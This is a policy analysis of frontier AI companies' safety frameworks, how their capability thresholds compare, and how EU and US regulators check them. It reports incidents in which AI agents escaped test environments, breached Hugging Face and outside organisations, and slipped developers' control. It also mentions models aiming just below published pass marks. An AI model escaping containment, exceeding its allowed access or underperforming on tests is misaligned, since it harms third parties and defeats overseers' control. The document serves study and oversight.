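| OpenAI, compliance framework | Tiers 1 to 3 | No safeguard named for a particular tier; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
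| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Similar protections for more uses; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | An account in Risk Reports of the models' abilities and tendencies, and of how Anthropic monitors them |
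| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Automated research | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, and outside review of Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked level for weapons | An assessment of the remaining risk before full public release |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for weapons and manipulation | A safety case before public release |
| Meta, 2025 framework | High | No release |
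| Meta, 2025 framework | Critical | Stop development |
| xAI, June 2026 framework | No published tiers | Development, release and use only if xAI finds the risks acceptable |

Reaching a "critical" level has very different consequences across these documents. Google DeepMind can release a model at its critical level for weapons if it approves the safety case, and OpenAI released Astra after adding safeguards. The Future of Life Institute summarised Meta's 2025 framework as requiring the company to stop developing a critical model. Meta ruled out release even at its "high" level, at which a model gives significant uplift without uniquely enabling a catastrophe. Meta tied consequences to levels more directly than the others did, although its staff still had to judge what counted as significant uplift.

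xAI ties some safeguards to what a user asks for. Under its December framework, its models applied heightened safeguards to any prompt that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of contributing to large-scale violence or weapons of mass destruction. The June version refers to prompts that "demonstrate intent" to develop, use or spread such weapons. On a strict reading this is narrower, because a careful user can ask about a dangerous method without revealing why. xAI does still use filters on CBRN topics, which may catch many of these requests.

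### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic released both models in September 2026. In its summaries of the test results, it treats each model as having reached CB-1, the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It found that neither had reached CB-2, the other weapons threshold.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still have different safeguards. Sonnet 5.5 has the protections Anthropic used for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader ones, which also limit access to biology research abilities that people could use for good or harm. Anthropic plans to extend protections to more uses at CB-2, so it seems to have taken part of that step before declaring the threshold crossed. This is cautious and may be a sensible response to an ambiguous threshold. It also means that knowing a model is at CB-1 isn't enough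 to tell which safeguards it has.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not reached the higher thresholds largely because Opus 5.5 had not reached them and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests. It also found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research. Comparing models this way saves a lot of testing, but an error about the stronger model could carry over to the weaker one.

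A comparison of general ability can also miss a narrow strength. Because the small Claude Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests of its chemical and biological abilities before releasing it in October. On one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences, it did better than Opus 5 and the much larger Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2, because it estimated that the model was well behind Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in developing new biological weapons, and none of those three had reached the threshold. It also noted that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

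## Outside evidence on convergence and its causes

Researchers outside the companies have counted, scored and compared safety frameworks since 2024. Most measured common structure, checking whether frameworks have the same parts or cover the same topics. One study from July 2026 tried to place several companies' thresholds on a single scale of danger, which is closer to measuring whether companies set their thresholds at the same level. None of these studies was designed to test whether the Code or SB 53 caused companies to change, though some of their data are relevant to that question.

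### The parts that frameworks share

METR compared the same twelve companies' frameworks in March 2025, four months before the final Code, and in December 2025, five months after it. Each time it looked for nine elements.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | None |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
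| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI dropped |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |
| Rules for updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |

The same nine companies had capability thresholds on both dates. Across all the elements, the total rose only from 84 of a possible 108 to 89, and even that may overstate the change. Three of the six additions belong to Cohere and NVIDIA, but Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tried to collect every public version of the twelve frameworks and found only one labelled version from each of the two. METR probably read the same text more generously the second time, although a company can also replace a file without changing its version number.

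METR's method is also biased towards finding agreement. METR drew up the nine elements in 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for them in the nine later frameworks, so a feature that the first three did not share had little chance of making the list. Because a lax threshold counts as much as a strict one, the count is good evidence that the frameworks share a structure, but it can't show whether their thresholds are equally strict.

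The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review published in February, describes a similar pattern without giving counts. Many frameworks use threat models, adversarial testing and tests for dangerous capabilities. They differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require tests, and how much buffer they leave between a test result and a threshold. Some companies would only pause development where others would consider deleting a model's weights.

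In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code's measures with the practices of eight developers, without scoring them. Measure 8.1, for example, requires a signatory to give a committee or independent body oversight of its risk management, and to appoint someone, such as a head of internal audit, to check that the process is adequate. The institute found board-level oversight at Anthropic and OpenAI. It found no oversight body in xAI's framework, and no audit function in xAI's or Meta's. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter and Meta had not, so at that date signing did not guarantee a closer match to the Code. The comparison covers processes and provides little evidence on how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold.

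Laws have converged in much the same way. A CSIS analysis that runs to June 2026 compared nine texts: six state laws and bills, the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to lawmakers. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. They differ on which businesses have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

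CSIS found four duties everywhere. It places thresholds in a second group, which appears in most of the laws but "not necessarily" in the Seoul commitments or Anthropic's proposal. This understates the agreement, because the companies at Seoul did promise to set thresholds.

### How much the frameworks promise

Scoring goes further than counting because it rewards detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

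Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing practice on every criterion.

The gap between the median and the ceiling roughly measures convergence, since it would be zero if all twelve companies had written the same framework. Overall, it is 36 percentage points. It is widest for governance, at 55 points, and narrowest for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, at 22 points. The companies are most alike on thresholds partly because none of them scores well there.

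The weakest criteria explain why thresholds are hard to compare:

- No company scored above 10% for processes to identify new kinds of risk.
- Every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and none expressed this as a combination of severity and probability.
- Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift counts.
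- The median was 6% for ways to assure that a model will not escape control.

The researchers scored whether a framework describes a process, so a high score doesn't mean a company's thresholds are strict. They warn that a company could score well on thresholds that are too high to catch dangerous models. Rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this ranking, but AI Lab Watch, another group that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

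The scores describe texts from 2025. For Anthropic, the researchers used the May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive than the company's December 2025 compliance framework. No one appears to have applied the same 65 criteria to the 2026 texts. For the Future of Life Institute's more recent Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. Those grades cover a company's conduct as a whole, so two companies could get the same grade with very different thresholds.

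### What companies changed when they revised

Zhu's September 2026 study comes closest to a rescoring. It tracks 710 commitments across twelve framework revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted as a commitment any statement about what the company does or will do, from "must" to "may", and recorded whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document.

Companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases (75%) they weakened, removed or moved them. They also added 173 new ones. If every addition counts as a strengthening, about 250 changes strengthened commitments and 230 went the other way. That reading is generous, because even a new sentence beginning "we may" counts as an addition. But the 75% figure excludes additions, so on its own it makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were.

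Of the material changes, 69 concerned triggers and thresholds, and Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from these. Google DeepMind, for instance, gave a doubling of speed as an example of substantially faster AI research, then dropped the example. Removing such a number makes it harder for outsiders to compare a company's threshold with other companies' thresholds, even if the new wording looks more like theirs.

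Readers also can't rely on companies to point out such changes. When companies published accounts of their revisions, they omitted 30% of the material changes, and they either omitted or described only in general terms 64% of them.

These figures rest heavily on judgement. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the repeat checks, and no second person coded the commitments independently. The models agreed well with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well about whether the company had announced the change. The study measures changes in structure and in the strength of commitments, but not how dangerous a model would have to be to cross any threshold.

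### Comparing levels of danger

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring a common threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They want a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared test for it. They tried to derive such a threshold for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

For cyberattacks, they found that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold had no equivalent at the other two companies. The match between High and Google DeepMind's level is loose, because OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether severe additional harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

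To translate between them, Anterola and colleagues use expected harm. For each kind of attack they calculate:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

The expected annual harm from one kind of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm added by AI is the difference between this figure with and without AI, summed over all kinds of attack. If criminals make 10,000 attempts a year on small firms, 5% succeed, and each success costs $100,000, the expected harm is $50 million. A model that doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate would raise the harm to $200 million, adding $150 million.

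They then multiply the result by a figure for how widely the company releases the model. The figure is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower if access is restricted, and possibly higher if anyone can download it. If limiting the model to vetted users cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example would fall to $15 million.

The method makes different thresholds comparable, but its results depend on the quality of its inputs. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and use their own judgement for many of the other values. On their central assumptions, a company would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of its level under full public access to keep the added harm from a model with advanced cyber abilities below $1 billion. They take the $1 billion from SB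 53, and acknowledge that the law applies it to a single incident, whereas they apply it to a yearly total.

Their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on these sums. A model would reach the lowest cyber level if it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network within 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. None of the earlier models they list succeeded.

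Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a verdict doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single completed attack is enough to put the lower end above zero. The strictness of the threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success would complete at least one attack in ten attempts about 40% of the time, and at least one in thirty about 79% of the time. They ask testers to fix the number in advance, but two companies' results would be comparable only if both fixed the same number.

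They conclude that a shared threshold for automated research, based on the speed of AI progress, would already fit the wording of all three companies. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, even though the companies' wording is most alike on weapons. The companies similarly describe a novice with a known weapon, but a shared number would be arbitrary without evidence of how much harm a given amount of help would cause.

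The study covers only the companies' voluntary policies, so it leaves out the cyber tiers in Anthropic's compliance framework. Comparing the documents that bind companies in California might show more agreement on which risks need thresholds, but Anthropic would have to make its tiers precise enough to compare.

### What existed before July 2025

The timing makes the Seoul commitments a better explanation than the Code or SB 53 for why so many frameworks had the same parts. Thresholds, safeguards tied to them and conditions for stopping all appear in METR's 2024 comparison of the first three frameworks. By March 2025 nine more companies had published frameworks, after the Seoul commitments set a deadline for doing so.

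The risks that frameworks covered also changed little during 2025. METR's two lists differ for only three of the twelve companies. Anthropic's entry gained cyber operations as a subject for investigation, OpenAI's lost persuasion, and Google DeepMind's gained manipulation and a broader category of misalignment. The Anthropic and OpenAI changes come from documents dated May and April 2025, respectively, before the final Code.

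The larger additions came later. Google DeepMind set its manipulation threshold in September 2025, Anthropic added its cyber tiers in December, and OpenAI published loss-of-control tiers in May 2026. This order fits the idea that the rules filled gaps in frameworks whose basic design already existed.

Comparing frameworks from before and after July 2025 does not cleanly isolate the effect of the rules, however. Drafts of the Code were public by December 2024, so a company that revised its framework in the spring of 2025 may already have been preparing for it. The rules also drew on what companies had published, so features that predate the rules may have influenced them. Companies might also have adopted later features without the rules.

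### Companies under different rules

If the Code drove the changes, companies that signed it should have changed more than those that did not. Meta is the obvious comparison because it declined to sign but must still comply with the AI Act, and with SB 53 if its models exceed that law's computing threshold. The table uses Zhu's counts for revisions published in 2026. It leaves out Naver because only an English summary of its earlier version is public, which inflates its count of new commitments.

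| Framework revised in 2026 | Signed the Code? | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Commitments strengthened | Commitments added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (voluntary policy) | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Meta | No | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Meta, which did not sign the Code, added more than twice as many commitments as any signatory in the table. It is also one of only two companies in the table that strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. This counts against the view that signing the Code is what improves a framework. The rules may still have had an effect, because Meta may have used the Code as a guide to meeting the AI Act. Meta also had more to add, because its 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

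Anthropic's row shows a different problem. Zhu found that some of the company's promises about security audits had moved to its compliance framework. Researchers who look only at the voluntary policy will therefore overestimate how much the company weakened its promises under regulation.

Researchers can't confidently tell from outside which companies SB 53 binds. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above California's computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. If that list were complete, the law would not require Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta to publish a framework. But Anthropic has written a framework for SB 53, so the list is probably incomplete.

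Chinese developers are furthest from the influence of both rules, although the AI Act can apply to a model offered in the EU and SB 53 to any developer that is large enough. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. However, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had a written policy to notify a regulator, but not the public, if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Outside counts based on public frameworks can therefore miss a company's threshold.

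The gap between Chinese and Western developers in publishing frameworks predates the rules, although it looks like an effect of regulation. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments but had not published frameworks when SaferAI's researchers checked, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never joined. Western companies had published theirs by March 2025. Legal exposure also does not guarantee publication. Mistral AI is French and signed the Code, but the researchers listed it among the companies that had not published.

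### Why the sample cannot settle the cause

There are too few companies to test statistically whether the Code caused their frameworks to converge. Of seven large Western developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Meta), only Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. If researchers ranked the seven by how far their frameworks had moved towards the Code, the strongest possible evidence of an effect would be Meta coming last. But if the Code had no effect and the order was random, Meta would still come last one time in seven, or about 14%.

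Even this calculation wrongly assumes that the companies act independently. xAI's June 2026 framework shares a sentence with OpenAI's, so the two are not fully independent observations. SB 53 also took effect only five months after the final Code, and companies were releasing models with much stronger cyber abilities at about the same time.

Zhu compared revisions before and after SB 53 took effect. Weakening, removal and relocation made up 78% of changes to existing commitments beforehand and 72% afterwards, and companies disclosed their changes no better. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a July radio item about another outside review, blames self-policing in its headline. SB 53 had already been in force for six months by then, so self-policing can't fully explain the weakening,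 although the law lets companies write the rules they must follow.

Companies may also have become more alike because they copied one another, because the same experts advised companies and lawmakers, because their models became dangerous in similar ways, or because lawmakers wrote existing practice into the rules. CSIS makes the best-developed case for a shared origin, arguing that the laws evolved together rather than through a "Brussels effect", in which the EU exports its rules to the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's failed SB 1047 and then led a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote the California expert report that preceded SB 53. The same few companies lobbied in both the EU and California.

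This account persuasively explains why the laws resemble one another. It explains less about companies' thresholds, which CSIS did not compare. Shared advisers alone would not lead OpenAI to restore manipulation to its framework, since OpenAI had dropped that risk about a year earlier and only the Code requires companies to cover it. This kind of evidence, from one company's own texts, is stronger than any comparison across twelve companies. But it concerns which risks a framework mentions, and it doesn't show that the Code moved a threshold to a different level of danger.

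The New York and Illinois laws will not provide a much better test, because they will mostly bind the same companies. Researchers could learn more by recording a developer's thresholds before and after it first comes under the rules, as a start-up would when its revenue passes $500 million.

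## Who checks the thresholds

Outside researchers must rely on what companies publish, but regulators can demand more. They can examine whether a threshold's text contains what the law requires, whether the developer followed the threshold, and whether it is strict enough to catch dangerous models. Nearly every check now in force or planned covers the text and the developer's compliance with it. Only the European Commission's AI Office has a plausible way to challenge a threshold as too lax, and there is no public sign that it has tried.

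| Who checks | The text | Whether the developer followed it | Whether the threshold is strict enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Sees the full framework | Can demand documents and test the model | Can argue that a tier is not "appropriate" |
| External evaluators under the Code | No role | Test what the model can do | No formal role |
| California's Attorney General | Can sue over a missing or non-compliant framework | Can seek up to $1 million per violation | No direct power |
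| California's Office of Emergency Services | No role | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | No power |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Compare the framework with the law | Check every year | Outside the audit |

### What the AI Office can demand

Signatories send the AI Office their full frameworks, so the office can read tiers that the public may never see. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to compel developers to provide information and access to their models. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the rules.

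The Commission can demand every kind of access that a developer gives its own employees, and more, including the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to change the model's state during a test. The developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would trace the evaluators' actions, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare its next model for them.

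A developer might report that its model can't complete an attack on a company network and place the model in a middle cyber tier. The Commission could then run the attack itself, using better tools and the version without refusals that the developer's own testers use. A successful attack would be evidence that the developer had misjudged the tier.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider the experts' ties to AI developers, including contracts from at least the previous twelve months, and the developer may submit objections. This rule protects independence, but it may also count against some of the most experienced testers, because developers are their main customers.

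Two other outside groups have a role in Europe. A Scientific Panel of independent experts can issue an alert by simple majority, which lets the Commission request documents, evaluate a model and ask for measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Code calls for independent external evaluators to test each new model, and to test a signatory's most capable models at least every six months. METR notes that a signatory can skip external evaluation for a new model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. These evaluators can discover that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but the developer's own tiers still determine what follows.

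If the Commission suspects a breach of the AI Act, it can open formal proceedings and send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply. The maximum fine is 3% of annual sales, which would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach.

If the Commission has made a preliminary finding of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious harm, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. This power is the closest any of the rules come to a threshold set by a regulator, because the Commission could block a model whatever tier the company had put it in.

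The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers often. Ana Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 have to read the frameworks and Model Reports of every developer whose model poses systemic risk, while each large developer has teams producing new models and evidence every few months.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

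The Commission first used its powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. By October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. OpenAI's had breached Hugging Face, and a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

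OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Office asked about security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

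None of these topics is a threshold, though external evaluation comes closest because outside testers' results can help a developer decide which tier a model has reached. The Commission has not said that it is asking where any tier begins or whether one company's tiers are weaker than another's.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open them in December or January, but a spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

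The main legal obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because both breaches happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

If the Commission took that view, thresholds could come into the case indirectly, because it would have to ask why a developer's risk assessment had not foreseen the escape. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, which barely mention hacking, would be an obvious thing to examine.

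Harmful manipulation would be a more direct test of the threshold rules. OpenAI's public summary contains none of the tiers that the Code requires for that risk, but the AI Office can check the full framework for them. It wouldn't need to test a model, and the research exemption wouldn't help OpenAI if its models on the EU market lacked the tiers. No inquiry on this point has become public.

### California's lawsuit

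Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. California Business and Professions Code § 22757.15 (2026) penalizes a large developer for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and is capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

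The clause gives the Attorney General some power over how a framework describes its thresholds. The state could argue that a framework with only one empty sentence on thresholds was not a "compliant document", but not that a clearly described threshold was too high.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but so far the case is about containment. On 30 September 2026 he announced a subpoena in a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). In November he filed a suit that he described as concerning cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

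The caption of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. He says hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

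Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke "its own internal policies". SB 53 binds OpenAI only to its published framework, so breaking an internal policy would not necessarily violate that law. An SB 53 violation could still become part of the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes. No court has ruled on these questions yet.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. One reason may be that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Most of the categories METR lists involve death, injury or a full catastrophe. By contrast, the Code also requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

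The lawsuit also shows how little access the state has to developers' internal information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, he would have even more trouble getting the test results and meeting records he would need to prove that staff had ignored a threshold. SB 53 gives him no routine access to models, and unless he can obtain more, he sees the same redacted framework as the public. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

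### Internal-use summaries

Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Lawmakers first planned to make the assessments public, but settled for confidential summaries.

The office could learn from these summaries that a developer is internally using a model that has crossed one of the developer's thresholds. But the office can't sue, and each developer describes the risk in its own terms.

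From 1 January 2027, the office and the Attorney General must each publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Incidents are useful evidence about thresholds because they don't depend on a developer's tests. If a model in a low cyber tier broke into a hospital network, the next tier probably started too high or the developer had underestimated the model. But the office must anonymise and combine its information, so readers won't be able to connect an incident to a particular company's threshold.

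### Proposed changes and new audits

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August 2026 to strengthen it. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to propose changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

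These changes would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but they would not affect where any company sets its thresholds. They might make thresholds less important, because a developer would have to monitor every covered model in training, including those far below its top tier. SB 53 currently has no common requirement of this kind.

California also passed two laws in 2026 that create a registry of certified AI auditors and a commission on AI standards. De Boer reports in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that registration becomes mandatory on 1 January 2029, but that the laws don't yet require audits of any models. Certification could make later audits more credible, but certified auditors still need a standard to audit against. The commission may therefore matter more for thresholds than the registry, if it writes a standard for them.

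The European Commission is working on the same problem. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have.

Illinois will be the first of the three states to require audits. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide the materials the auditor needs but can require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy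 of the report.

The audit covers procedure. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model's hacking skills and adding extra monitoring for any model that reaches Tier 2. The auditor can ask for the test records, the minutes of the decision and proof that the monitoring is running. The public would find out if the company skipped the tests, but if its staff ran them and gave reasons for placing the model in Tier 1, the auditor would have little basis for objecting. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether Tier 2 starts at a sensible level or whether the model is safe.

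### How much detail a framework needs

A framework that lacks detail limits what anyone can check, because an auditor can compare a stated pass mark with the records but not a "holistic judgment".

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail as one of the choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and to let public bodies verify what companies say. They also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

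Their reasoning favours detailed frameworks, since a regulator can't verify a vague statement. But a published pass mark could also help a developer, or a model, aim just below it, and the mark may be useless a year later. As a compromise, developers could give the pass marks only to auditors and regulators. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety, and Illinois auditors will be able to read material that the public can't. Developers could then change a test as models improved, but they would have to show the auditor that they had not changed it to get a particular model through.

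SB 53 does not direct any agency to set a minimum level of detail for developers' frameworks. The Attorney General could gradually establish one by challenging frameworks that lack detail in court. New York may set a minimum sooner, because its law requires detail and creates an office that can write rules.

### Why enforcement can leave the gaps in place

Two companies might test their models on the same simulated attack on a corporate network. Company A adds safeguards once a model succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts, and Company B waits until a model succeeds in 6 of 10. If each then builds a model that succeeds in 3 of 10, only Company A adds safeguards. A regulator who checks each company against its own written threshold will find that both complied, although the public has less protection from the same dangerous ability in Company B's model.

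Better enforcement doesn't close this gap, and it makes a strict threshold more of a disadvantage. Yearly audits would make it easier to catch Company A breaking its own rule, but they would find no violation at Company B. Company A could remove its risk of being caught by raising its threshold to Company B's more dangerous level of 6 in 10 and publishing a justification.

The incentive is limited, because the penalties are small and a public retreat can damage a company's reputation. But xAI's removal of its two numerical limits in June 2026 is consistent with that incentive, though the company was also adapting its framework to the Code at the time.

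### The power to call a tier inadequate

The AI Office can use the Code's requirement that tiers be "appropriate" to challenge Company B's tier. The Office has every signatory's full framework, so it can compare their tiers directly, and it can now run the same test on all of their models. It could ask Company B why a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts needs no extra safeguards when Company A's experts think it does. It could also point out that frameworks have to be "state of the art" and that a competitor has already shown a stricter tier is workable.

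If Company B had no good answer, the Commission could go beyond the Code. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a developer to add safeguards when an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. It can also accept a company's commitments, make them binding, and reopen a closed case if the company breaks them. A company that ignored a request for safeguards would risk a fine.

Company B would have good grounds to defend itself. The Commission can't fine it for departing from the Code alone, so the Commission would have to show that the lax tier led to a breach of the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Company B could say that Company A is more cautious than the evidence justifies, and that one rival's choice is not an accepted standard. That defence might succeed for biological weapons, because the evidence is thin.

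Cyberattacks would make a better first case, because evaluators can run the same simulated attack on several models and check the results against real incidents. The AI Office would also have to publish its reasoning. If it settled the matter privately with Company B, no other developer would know which threshold it had considered too lax.
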